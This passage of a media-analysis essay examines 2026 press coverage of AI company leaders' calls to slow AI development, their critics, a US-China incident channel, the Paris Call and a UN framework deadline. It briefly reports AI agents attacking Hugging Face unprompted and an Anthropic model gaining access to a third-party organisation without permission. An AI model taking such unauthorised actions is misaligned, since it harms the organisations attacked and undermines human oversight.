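| Speed limit | AI that develops improved versions of itself | Research inside the companies |
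| Full pacing, "or even 'pause'" | The overall rate of AI development | Training, research and computing power across each country |

Amodei argues that under the speed limit, a country that slowed from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would lose little strategic advantage and could be much safer. He compares the limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

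The comparison supports the idea that enemies can agree on a limit while remaining enemies. It is less helpful on verification, because inspectors can count missiles but have no obvious way to measure the speed of research. An AI system might find a better training method without using any more chips. A halt to large training runs could be easier to check, since inspectors would only have to confirm that none had taken place, and MIRI's draft treaty counts chips and operations partly for that reason. So a halt is not necessarily the hardest agreement to enforce, even though Amodei considers it the hardest to reach.

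### How much time a lead can buy

Amodei thinks democracies can slow down somewhat without waiting for China. In a passage Berkowitz quoted, he wrote that their pacing "will be limited by the lead that U.S. companies have". If they slowed by more than that lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead.

To see how tight this limit could be, suppose the American lead is six months, in line with Scher and colleagues' rough estimate. Suppose also that both countries would otherwise advance at the same speed, and that China does not slow down.

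| American speed | How long the lead lasts | Total delay by then |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 6 months | 6 months |
| Half speed | 12 months | 6 months |
| Three-quarters speed | 24 months | 6 months |

If America has a six-month lead and develops AI at half speed, it loses half a month of that lead every month, so the lead lasts a year. By then, American AI is six months behind where it would have been. Slowing down more or less would change how long the lead lasts, but not the total delay. A six-month lead therefore allows a six-month delay, while Amodei hopes for a year or two.

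In *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Stan (2026) reported for The Next Web that Amodei also wanted Washington to block sales of powerful AI chips and chip-making machines to China, stop smugglers, and prevent the remote use of data centres in other countries. If such controls slowed China to three-quarters speed, the United States could run at half speed and still keep its lead for 24 months, gaining a year's delay.

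But the same controls would make Amodei's last step harder, because he would be asking Beijing to cooperate with a plan that deliberately holds it back. Someone could support the controls or a joint slowdown, or could support both in the belief that the controls give America leverage to get the slowdown. Readers couldn't see this conflict when reporters mentioned only the slowdown.

Berkowitz did report the limit, but presented it as an admission that a safety regime "only really works" if authoritarian governments take part. Amodei had claimed that democracies can use their lead for extra safety work without anyone else's help. If that lead were six months, Berkowitz's framing would imply that six months of extra safety work was worth nothing.

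### From agreement to doubt

Early headlines often reported only the agreement. Gulf News ran AFP's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* on Sunday with a subheading about rogue agents seizing the internet. Gibson's article on Monday reprinted the essay, so her readers could study the proposal themselves. But she said Amodei was writing in his personal capacity, which is hard to reconcile with a text that commits his company to admitting evaluators.

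By Monday, some headline writers had added doubts. The headline of Cheng's (2026) analysis for the entertainment trade site TheWrap, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, continued, "Is It Really a Turning Point?" Cheng set out Amodei's three steps near the top, so readers knew what was in doubt. Axios published *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) on Tuesday, and the AP's headline on Wednesday included the words "Putting it into practice is harder".

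Readers who are told that something is "harder" can ask what the obstacles are and whether anyone could remove them, while "unlikely" is a forecast that can discourage those questions. Olson's article is better than its headline because it explains the obstacles one by one. Near the end he calls the four companies' agreement "a huge leap forward" for regulation, though his last sentence repeats the headline's forecast that swift oversight is unlikely.

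The AP also published *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) the same Wednesday, so it had one headline about rare agreement and another about division. Both headlines were accurate, because four rivals had agreed on a direction and other technology leaders disliked the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. ABC News carried the first AP story as *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), and its summary under the headline mentioned only the agreement.

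The next table compares three Axios reports with the AP's story about putting the agreement into practice. These are selected examples, so they can't show how often journalists at other outlets raised the same doubts.

| Report | The proposal | Main obstacles | Who voiced doubts | A next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkowitz, 12 September | All three steps, briefly | Money and distrust between rivals | A venture capitalist | Evaluators and a national testing law |
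| Berkowitz, 13 September | Evaluators and a slower pace | Money and China | Sacks, with a quotation from Amodei on China | Pressure on the House to stay in session |
| Olson, 15 September | Outside evaluators | Distrust of the companies | Investors and Sacks | New evaluation organisations |
| Huamani and Chan, 16 September | All three steps and the ranking | Competition, profit, Trump and China | Academics, a think-tank researcher and a rival company's chief | Evaluators, liability and limits on resources |

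Two days after Axios reported that the four companies wanted a slower pace, Olson wrote that they had "endorsed a potential pause". Amodei had said in the essay that pacing does not mean halting training, and Altman said much the same on X. The error made the proposal sound more drastic and less likely. Olson also reported that the "suggested pause" had made global markets dip on Monday as investors wondered what a slowdown would do to economies.

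### Possible in theory

AP reporters Huamani and Chan asked a wider range of people than Axios did. One was Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at the Oxford Internet Institute. She said a slowdown was possible "in theory", but that the necessary cooperation between companies and governments was "highly unrealistic" because of "the current state of the world".

That phrase could refer to wars, trade disputes, particular presidents or all of them, and readers can't judge how long the obstacle might last without knowing which. But Wachter then suggested that governments could hold AI companies more responsible for the risks of their technology and limit data centres' access to electricity, water and other resources.

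One government could adopt either measure without waiting for the others, so her list is more hopeful than the phrase "highly unrealistic" suggests. But it doesn't offer a way out of the race. If only America restricted electricity for its data centres, its lead would shrink just as it would if its companies slowed down voluntarily. Liability might reduce the lead less if it mainly changed how companies test and deploy their models.

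Nick Reese, a former director of emerging technology policy at the US Department of Homeland Security, pointed the AP to airlines as a precedent. He said people judge airlines by whether they are on time and haven't crashed, and that "we don't tolerate commercial airline crashes, but we do tolerate significant AI failures." The comparison makes safety look like an ordinary expectation of an industry. But an airline that skips maintenance gains no advantage over its competitors if regulators ground it. Reese also told the AP that treating China as an existential adversary discourages collaboration.

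Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said independent auditing remains "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until the companies settle their commitments and make them public. She also wanted scientifically valid ways to test models, without which regulation would have less force.

Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made a related objection to Amodei's comparison with the supervisors inside banks. Banking regulators, he pointed out, are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited in by Anthropic could report a broken promise but not punish it. Amodei's essay partly answers this by asking governments to require the same access at other companies. On the first day, Berkowitz also quoted Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, who wanted a national testing law "with the power to block" unsafe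 models. Such a law would be much closer to bank supervision than inviting evaluators in.

People also disagreed about which evaluators to trust. Amodei suggested METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and had investigated the Hugging Face incident. Olson reported that sceptics objected to METR's financial and personal ties to Anthropic, and that other safety organisations employ former staff of the big companies or accept free use of their models. Olson also reported that some people with connections in Washington were considering setting up their own evaluation organisations. These objections are more useful than a general remark about greed, because readers can see from them what a credible evaluator would have to avoid.

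### Opponents of the plan

David Sacks, a technology investor who had advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an industry's attempt to shape the rules in its own favour. Berkowitz called Sacks a former Trump official, and two days later Olson called him the White House AI adviser. The difference affects whether readers think the government or a private investor had rejected the plan.

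His dare is a poor test of sincerity, because a company that wants everyone to slow down may still refuse to go first, whether it is in a prisoner's dilemma or in an assurance game with rivals it distrusts. But it is fair to hold Altman to his public statement that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety.

Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley also argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead. It would if every company had to advance at the same reduced speed, but smaller competitors could catch up if the rules only capped capability. Amodei's phrase "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress" sounds more like a limit on speed than a cap, and a reporter could usefully have asked him which he meant.

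Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, so Amodei wants the US government to let the companies coordinate. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, said in a response quoted by Huamani and Chan that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Gomez competes with those companies, but his objection is reasonable even if he is acting out of self-interest. It supports letting governments and smaller companies help write the rules, which would not require giving up on a slowdown.

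Olson wrote that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had embraced open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. Chinese startups made most of the best ones. Because China was unlikely to join a voluntary slowdown, Olson wrote, controlling AI could mean banning or restricting Chinese models, and many American businesses that use them to save money might revolt. Readers learn who would lose from such restrictions, which is more informative than saying the industry has a lot of money at stake.

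Republican leaders mostly talked about China. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites Reuters, reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said America could not have a moratorium without losing its edge, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold the companies accountable but stay ahead of China. Johnson was rejecting something Amodei had not proposed, since Amodei's idea was to slow down while keeping some of America's lead.

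News reports explained Trump's own objections less fully. Huamani and Chan listed pushback from the president among the obstacles and wrote that his administration had long favoured light regulation in the hope of outpacing China. In *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, Forlini (2026) wrote in Fortune that both presidents, who were due to meet the following week, seemed uninterested in the idea and perhaps even hostile to it.

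Amodei said companies needed government support to coordinate fully. Johnson said companies could regulate themselves, and Sacks told them to do so. If each side waits for the other, the pace won't slow even if both would accept a slower one. Reporters who quoted only one side made the obstacle look simpler than it was.

### Sanders's ban as the extreme alternative

Senator Bernie Sanders wanted Congress to do far more than Amodei did. Berkowitz gave Sanders's proposal one sentence, calling it a "more extreme alternative" that would force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. That sentence immediately follows a suggestion that putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid "a crackdown that's not on its terms".

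Placed there, Sanders's ban mainly helps explain why company leaders might prefer a milder plan. Readers don't learn how the law would define the most advanced AI, how officials would detect a violation or what they would do about other countries. The signatories of the October 2025 statement had also left these questions open, and a senator's proposal would have been a good occasion to ask them.

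Calling the ban extreme is reasonable if the word only compares it with pacing, since a ban would stop companies from building something that Amodei wants them to build carefully. But many of the scientists who signed the 2025 statement had asked for much the same thing as Sanders, so a reader who knew only the Axios article might have thought he was further from expert opinion than he was. The article presented the restraint that company leaders had called for as the moderate position, and a prohibition as something they might avoid by acting first.

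The same article includes some evidence that Congress could act. The midterm elections were 51 days away, and legislators were begging Johnson to keep the House in session to deal with AI. Zahra Timsah, who runs an AI governance company, told the AP that senators from both parties had started to advance different forms of oversight. Voters could ask candidates about any of these efforts, though none amounts to a treaty.

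### Routes to an agreement

Specialists in foreign policy and law tended to ask a different question from the business press. Fortune's headline predicted that Trump and Xi would not agree. A day earlier, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, had published *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), whose title continued, "Don't count them out either." Both pieces warned readers not to expect much, but the Atlantic Council also gave them a reason to watch what happened. Its summary reported that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' meeting.

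In *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026), the Atlantic Council think tank had already asked its experts to assess the companies' commitments. Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, instead examined what would make a slowdown possible. They warned at the outset that most institutions, including governments, could not keep up with AI. A writer who starts with the conditions for success can be as pessimistic as Fortune and still tell readers what would have to change.

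Harold Hongju Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, and Beatrice Walton (2026) argued in the legal journal Just Security that the warnings demanded urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Their article, *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, addressed the people who might have to draft an agreement. They were calling for legal work to begin, whereas the Atlantic Council was judging whether two particular leaders might cooperate. The two positions are compatible, because lawyers can prepare the text of an agreement before presidents are willing to sign it, and a summit offers little without something to negotiate over.

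### When the racers ask for restraint

Most of the people who would have had to pause did not sign the 2023 letter. That was no longer an excuse by the evening of 12 September 2026, after Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei had all publicly endorsed a common direction within nine hours. In April, Grace had named the same four and asked why coordination should not be "fairly tractable for them".

Their agreement is some evidence against the idea that competitors can never coordinate, but a company gives up much less by endorsing a direction than by holding back a model. In the earlier assurance game, suppose a company benefits from pausing only if all three of the others pause too. With the same payoffs, it should pause if it thinks there is a better than even chance that all three will. If it treats their decisions as independent and equally likely, it needs about 79 percent confidence in each,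 because 0.79 cubed is roughly one half. Public promises might raise that confidence a little. Amodei and Altman had both promised to admit evaluators with access badges and company laptops, who could raise it much more if rivals trusted their reports.

The leaders' status also changed what reporters doubted about them. The head of a leading AI company is hard to portray as naive about the industry, and reporters in the coverage discussed here rarely did so. They questioned his motives instead. Olson wrote that Anthropic was expected to file within days for a share sale that would raise $100 billion and value it at $2 trillion, while its leaders warned that their product might destroy humanity. The investor Gavin Baker thought Amodei was sincere but said that his proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term".

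This suspicion began before September. In June, Anthropic suggested a "global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause AI, loosely modeled on treaties on intermediate-range missiles. Scientific American noted that the company gave few specifics, and quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who didn't think it was "a genuine call to slow down". By September, Amodei had offered a ranking of agreements and promised to admit evaluators. This gave reporters more to check than his sincerity, though it doesn't prove Giansiracusa wrong.

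Plans to sell shares offered an early check on how serious the leaders were. OpenAI's leader told Fortune that the company would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Berkowitz reported this as a blow to hopes of a blockbuster sale. Anthropic went ahead with its plans, and Karpf took this as a sign of how concerned Amodei really was. A share sale would not by itself make Anthropic train models faster, though investors might press it to. A better test would be whether the company held back a model that its evaluators considered unsafe while a competitor released one.

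Berkowitz made restraint look less costly than most of these critics did. He wrote that most people realise there is too much money at stake simply to stop, but that the choice might be between "historic riches and slightly less historic riches". His report the day before ended with the possibility that the industry "simply continues hurtling toward an incredibly uncertain future". Together, the two pieces gave readers a credible danger and a plan with at least one step already promised, but they left very different impressions of whether anyone would take the remaining steps.

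## Press critics on the September 2026 coverage

Two days after Amodei published his essay, writers were already attacking how journalists had covered the warnings about AI. Some thought reporters were giving the industry free advertising. Others accused television networks of spreading panic to win support for regulation. An Irish columnist complained that the public lacked answers. These are selected examples of published criticism, so they don't show how many readers agreed.

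Much of the criticism concerned two statements from earlier that week. Coxon's resignation post had drawn more than 110 million views on X by 9 September, when Axios published *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, had publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent.

### Doom as advertising

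Richard Seymour argued in *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, that the warnings were "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined that word for criticism that both relies on hype and adds to it. By this reasoning, a machine that could kill everyone must be powerful enough to deserve a huge share of society's resources. Seymour thought people in the industry used the risk to justify their work, on the grounds that if careful people did not build the technology, worse people would. He did not accuse Coxon or Hubinger of lying.

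That justification is the logic of the race, and it would lapse if the companies slowed down together and could check on each other.

Seymour also disputed the danger. He wrote that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, and that researchers who describe its goals observe regular behaviour and then imagine a cause inside the machine. This is a reasonable position in the philosophy of mind, but it does less to rule out the danger than he suggests, because AI agents attacked Hugging Face whether or not they had goals in his sense.

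In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published by the left-wing news site The Intercept, Natasha Lennard (2026) thought guessing what the executives believed was a waste of time. Whether or not they believed their warnings, talk of extinction was "highly convenient" for them, in her view, because it drew attention away from known harms. She noted that the warnings came just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms.

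Lennard complains that stories about extinction draw attention away from problems such as pollution and war, and experiments can test whether they make people care less about those problems. The same policy could help with both kinds of problem. For example, Wachter suggested to the AP that governments limit data centres' electricity and water, which might slow AI development and also please people living nearby.

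In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, the technology writer Karl Bode (2026) called extinction by software "a completely unsubstantiated claim" and complained that the words "corruption" and "deregulation" were missing from the coverage. But he accepted that automated hacking had become frighteningly fast, and that people might use AI agents to develop biological weapons or bring down a power grid.

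Two of Bode's criticisms are misplaced. He wrote that Coxon feared software would gain "full human-level awareness", and later that the press had told the public this had already happened. Neither Axios nor PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) reported anything of the kind. On PBS, the Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar described a possible future in which AI systems train themselves and learn to reject human commands. Bode also mocked Coxon for spending only four months at Anthropic, but Ramkumar reported that Coxon had previously spent a few years at OpenAI, where he helped train some of its most advanced models.

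On 24 September, Bode (2026) wrote in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* that nobody was actually "pacing the frontier". He was right that the company leaders had not announced a slower schedule, though only 12 days had passed since Amodei's essay. He also predicted that corruption in Washington would prevent any AI regulation in the public interest from passing. Voters can at least do something about corruption, but Bode expected the press to keep avoiding the subject.

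Bode thought Coxon had been at Anthropic too briefly to know much. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, distrusted the industry's experts for a different reason. According to the summary under his headline, working in AI makes people less reliable commentators on it. Accepting both arguments would leave reporters with almost no insiders to quote.

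The summary of a second article by Ball, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". But Seymour traced the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. MIRI, which campaigns to stop the AI companies, has also promoted it for years.

David Marcus (2026), in *Big Tech invented AI doomsday to duck real life problems*, made the distraction argument to Fox News readers. The neglected problems he listed differed from Lennard's and included social media addiction, algorithmic bias and the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. He also accused Democrats of wanting to "regulate industry to death". Marcus called extinction by AI an absurd notion that nobody could explain, and suggested keeping humans as fail-safes. But Ramkumar had explained one version of it on national television a week earlier, and the agents in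 the Hugging Face attack acted without anyone telling them to.

### Panic on television

NewsBusters, a website of the conservative Media Research Center, watches for liberal bias in the news. In *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, its analyst Jorge Bonilla (2026) compared three evening broadcasts from 14 September. In his view, ABC and NBC echoed "hysterical fears of an AI Apocalypse", while CBS let viewers decide for themselves. He suspected a media campaign for the regulatory capture Sacks had warned of.

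Fox News' *Networks embrace their latest form of panic* (2026), a column by Tim Graham, quoted two other broadcasts from that week. Savannah Guthrie began NBC's morning programme "Today" with the words "Doomsday warning!", which is hard to defend as sober journalism, but she immediately added that leading AI developers were calling for a slowdown. David Muir opened ABC's evening news with President Trump's rejection of the warnings, and added that three rival companies wanted to slow down. Both presenters mentioned a remedy along with the danger, but the quoted sentences did not explain what a slowdown would involve.

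Graham complained that the networks broadcast "Forecasts, not facts". The complaint is fair about the extinction estimate, but he also reported that NBC's guest, Josh Tyrangiel of The Atlantic, had explained his alarm by describing the Hugging Face attack, which had already happened. Graham missed a better criticism, which is that Muir credited the 10 percent estimate to "a former AI researcher", although it came from Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic. The mistake matters because viewers might reasonably trust someone who has left a company more than someone who still works there.

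Bonilla's praise of CBS rests on his own judgement of one evening. A fair test would use full transcripts from several evenings and readers who didn't know which network they were judging. CBS's summary of another of its reports, *Anthropic model gains access to third-party organization without permission, company says*, repeats Hubinger's warning that AI "could kill all humans". It adds only that people now want "a global conversation about risk and safety", a vaguer remedy than the slowdown mentioned on ABC and NBC.

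NewsBusters soon stopped making an exception for CBS. On 30 September, Curtis Houck (2026), in *We Are DOOMED*, accused the morning programmes of ABC and CBS of melting down because a White House summit had ended without new regulations. He called the missing regulations "iron-fisted" and a government takeover of the industry. It is odd to suspect the networks both of helping AI companies get favourable rules and of wanting the government to take those companies over. The two charges are compatible if strict rules would hurt small companies more than large ones, but the critics need to say which rules they mean.

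*Fox News: Who Cares if AI Kills Us All!* (2026), Decoding Fox News' newsletter summary of 20 hours of the channel's output, made the opposite complaint, accusing Fox of "defending the AI industry". In the same week, Marcus's column attacked the industry's leaders but also opposed the regulation some of them had requested.

### What a selfish motive can prove

The critics disagreed about what the companies stood to gain. In August, Geoff Mulgan's *The AI distraction machine* (2026) had argued that technology leaders talk about risk to avoid regulation, and that they pay for ethics centres and safety work instead of accepting laws. Mark O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, suspected that they were after money.

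| Critic | Where | What the companies supposedly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Seymour | Jacobin | Investment |
| O'Connell | The Irish Times | Investment |
| Lennard | The Intercept | Less attention to known harms |
| Marcus | Fox News | Less attention to social media, liability and bias |
| Bode | His own newsletter | Inflated claims for their software, protectionist laws |
| Bonilla | NewsBusters | Favourable regulation |
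| Mulgan | Arguably | Freedom from binding regulation |

All seven encourage the gesture reading, because they invite readers to treat the industry's warnings, and any call for restraint that follows, as part of a business plan. The seven include a socialist magazine and a Fox columnist, who probably agree on little else about the economy.

Some of these motives could coexist, and companies may want different things. When OpenAI and Anthropic backed their employees' petition on pacing in July, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, according to Semafor's *AI leaders back calls for US to pace tech development* (2026). But if asking for laws and resisting them both count as proof of self-interest, no evidence could disprove the accusation. Reporters could make it testable by asking each company which bill it supports, and whether smaller competitors could afford to comply.

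The evidence about investment is mixed. Jacobin says in a caption that the warnings have not hurt business, but Lennard noted that AI shares had fallen during the latest round. A few days of share prices are weak evidence of what investors will do over several years.

Journalists and researchers offered some answers to the charge that the warnings were publicity. Axios reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as "fear marketing" ahead of Anthropic's share sale, but noted that prominent people had voiced similar fears for years. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent. That history is evidence against a stunt timed for the sale, but not against Seymour's broader claim that such fears have long attracted money. Ramkumar told PBS that Coxon had left the industry and so did not necessarily have anything to gain. Coxon wrote that executives tone down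 their fears for the press, adding, "I hear the same people express fear privately."

By exposing a company's motive for warning about AI, a critic can at most show that the warning isn't evidence of danger. That doesn't make the danger any less likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that AI seriously threatens human survival. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not the threat was real, the reader should stay at 10 percent. If a researcher is four times as likely to resign and speak out when the threat is real, the resignation should raise the reader's estimate to about 31 percent.

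A selfish motive is even weaker evidence of whether rivals can coordinate. Neither side in an assurance game has to be generous, and Anthropic has a reason to keep to a common limit if it would profit from one. A company that only wants to look responsible will probably cheat when it can, so any agreement needs inspectors and penalties. The critics have good reason to distrust voluntary promises, but that distrust can equally support a treaty.

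### Newport's fairy tale

In a June interview for Amanpour and Company's *Doom Trolling* (2026), Cal Newport, a computer science professor, accused the industry of misleading people. By September, conversations with his sources had increasingly persuaded him that the companies really believed in their futurist ideas. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot build a superintelligence. He wrote that nobody knows how to make one or whether it is possible, and that enlarging today's language models would not be nearly enough. He dismissed the idea that the models will program better versions of themselves as a story futurists have told since the 1960s.

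Newport wanted someone to intervene, even though his view implies that a ban on superintelligence would forbid something the companies can't do. He thought pursuing superintelligence made the companies reckless, and compared the experiments behind the Hugging Face attack to releasing a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway. He added that slowing OpenAI and Anthropic would not halt AI in general, because systems that drive cars or study proteins have little to do with language models.

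His confidence about the danger is hard to reconcile with what happened in 2026. One of his readers objected that AI had gone from about 2 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning, to solving it completely within months. The reader wrote this slightly before it happened. In March, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the leading models scored under 1 percent on the test, while humans could solve every environment in it. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

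AI systems are also doing some of the work that Newport treated as futurist storytelling. Anthropic estimated in September that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and a high score on a reasoning test doesn't show that a system is superintelligent. But Newport's forecast depends on many technical innovations being far away, and AI is now helping researchers look for them.

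If Newport is right, common-sense safety rules for experiments could prevent most of the harm, and one country could adopt them without worrying much about a race. MIRI's treaty would then be a burdensome way to prevent something that was not going to happen. If he is wrong, safety rules for experiments would still let careful companies build a superintelligence, which supporters of a ban think nobody yet knows how to do safely.

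### Whom to believe

Hugh Linehan's (2026) Irish Times article, *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, has a subheading complaining that the coverage "leaves us uncomfortably short on answers". In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the British campaign Pull the Plug, Ioan Marc Jones (2026) similarly complained that journalists "parrot the round numbers and seldom ask for evidence", so people no longer know what to believe.

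Jones has a good point about the numbers. An engineer can estimate how often a type of aircraft crashes by counting flights and crashes, but there are no past superintelligences to count. Axios explained that a 10 percent estimate can be shorthand inside a laboratory for enormous uncertainty, then asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety giving one-in-ten odds of catastrophe for the next generation of aircraft. The comparison shows why people were alarmed, but it also makes a personal judgement sound like an engineer's failure rate.

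PBS News Hour gave its viewers more information than Linehan's complaint suggests. In seven minutes, Ramkumar explained how a catastrophe might happen, answered the charge of self-interest and reported that Congress could not agree on what regulation should look like. He also said that Coxon and others wanted the United States, China and other leading economies to agree on a coordinated slowdown if AI became too powerful.

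Ramkumar called this "a long shot right now" and moved on. The presenter, Geoff Bennett, thanked him for delivering "all this doom and gloom with a smile", and laughter followed. Viewers learned that the danger might be real and the remedy was unlikely, which comes close to encouraging fatalism. Nobody mentioned how the United States and China might check on each other, which a former arms inspector could have explained in another minute or two.

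## October to December 2026: offers, talks and a global deadline

The coordinated slowdown that Ramkumar called "a long shot" would at least require the United States and China to discuss AI, which they agreed to do in late September 2026. Over the next ten weeks, governments and companies signed a declaration in Paris, the head of the United Nations set a deadline, and the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic each made a conditional offer. Journalists could now check what a document committed its signatories to and who they were. The articles discussed here are chosen examples, so they don't show how most outlets covered these events.

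### A hotline between Washington and Beijing

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington, and on 25 September the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. China confirmed it the next day. The two governments also planned to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits by November.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an International Business Times article reposted by ChinaTechNews, quotes both announcements. China calls the talks an "AI Dialogue", while the United States calls them a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Trump dislikes the term "AI" and wants to replace it, so the American name covers AI of every kind. A reader who saw only the White House's wording could easily have thought the two countries had agreed to discuss superintelligence.

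The headline of that article compared the channel to a nuclear hotline. AFP was less enthusiastic. Its report in New Vision, *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026), called the summit "short on breakthroughs" in its first sentence. A Manila Times report, *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), found more pomp than substance and also covered coal, tariffs and two pandas for an American zoo. Wu's AP story, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), also reported no major breakthroughs, but added that some experts thought the steps were important because working groups could stop problems from escalating. Fortune ran the same AP story as *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), and the rest of its headline mentions tariffs.

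Only the AP's experts came close to treating the channel as evidence that a larger agreement was possible. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement and that American officials had announced plans for the incident line before the leaders met. The rest of the title, "Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking", gives a reason to value the channel even if it leads to nothing else.

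The nuclear comparison supports both the hopeful and the cautious reports. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963, the same summer they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, but they took almost nine more years to agree on any limits to their missiles. An AI hotline would let one government warn the other about a runaway agent, but because neither could use it to count the other's chips or see its training runs, it would do little to give each side the confidence it needs to stop racing.

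### The Paris Call

On 9 November, President Macron of France hosted about 50 politicians, company leaders and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The full text, which the Dutch government published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits the signatories to common methods for evaluating the most advanced models, faster alerts about serious incidents and safe channels for whistleblowers. Developers also promise to be able to shut down their own models, even during training, by means such as "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns". Such a pause means a company switching off a model that misbehaves, and the declaration does not limit how capable the company's next model may be.

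Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, covered the declaration for The Next Web. The rest of the headline, "but safety group says it lacks teeth", referred to the French group CeSIA. The coverage presented the declaration as a gesture, but readers could check that judgment because the subheading identified what was missing: shared limits on risk. Stanciuc also reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had joined the discussion.

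Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* instead led with Macron's account, in which participants backed independent public assessments of advanced models. The declaration endorses independent evaluation in general terms, but the developers say in their own paragraph that they will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices". A company could meet those terms by carrying on as before. Readers who saw only Macron's account would have expected more than the companies had promised.

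The list of signatories was also growing while reporters wrote about it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six countries and ten companies and said others could still join. By the next morning, the Dutch list had nine countries, including the newly added Japan, Sierra Leone and United Kingdom, but no longer had the Japanese company Sakana AI. Stanciuc's article still listed six countries that evening. The United Kingdom's signature was worth reporting because Google DeepMind is based there, though Google itself had not signed.

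The French and Dutch copies list "verification" among the most urgent tasks, but the Canadian copy omits the word, perhaps because Canada published an earlier draft. The difference is small and the text is non-binding, but any stronger agreement would need verification.

### A year to agree on a framework

On 23 November, at the end of a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Al Jazeera put the deadline in its headline, and Dominican Republic Post ran the same one, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). AFP's report, published in The Express Tribune as *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), added that countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime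 and basic requirements for oversight.

The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) changed "within a year" to "by next year", which in late November could mean within six weeks. But it included the useful context that in September several company leaders had signed an agreement with Trump that relied mainly on self-regulation.

The Dominican Republic Post mentioned in its subheading that Guterres's term was nearly over. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline Guterres set. That is a better reason for doubt than a general remark about the UN, though it doesn't make the request empty.

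Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports the speech Guterres gave to the Security Council the next day. He asked for common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to evaluate and verify their risks. He also called for a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons. He did not ask for a pause in AI development, and he did not clearly ask for a treaty on AI in general. He again used the word "framework", and governments could meet that request with voluntary standards.

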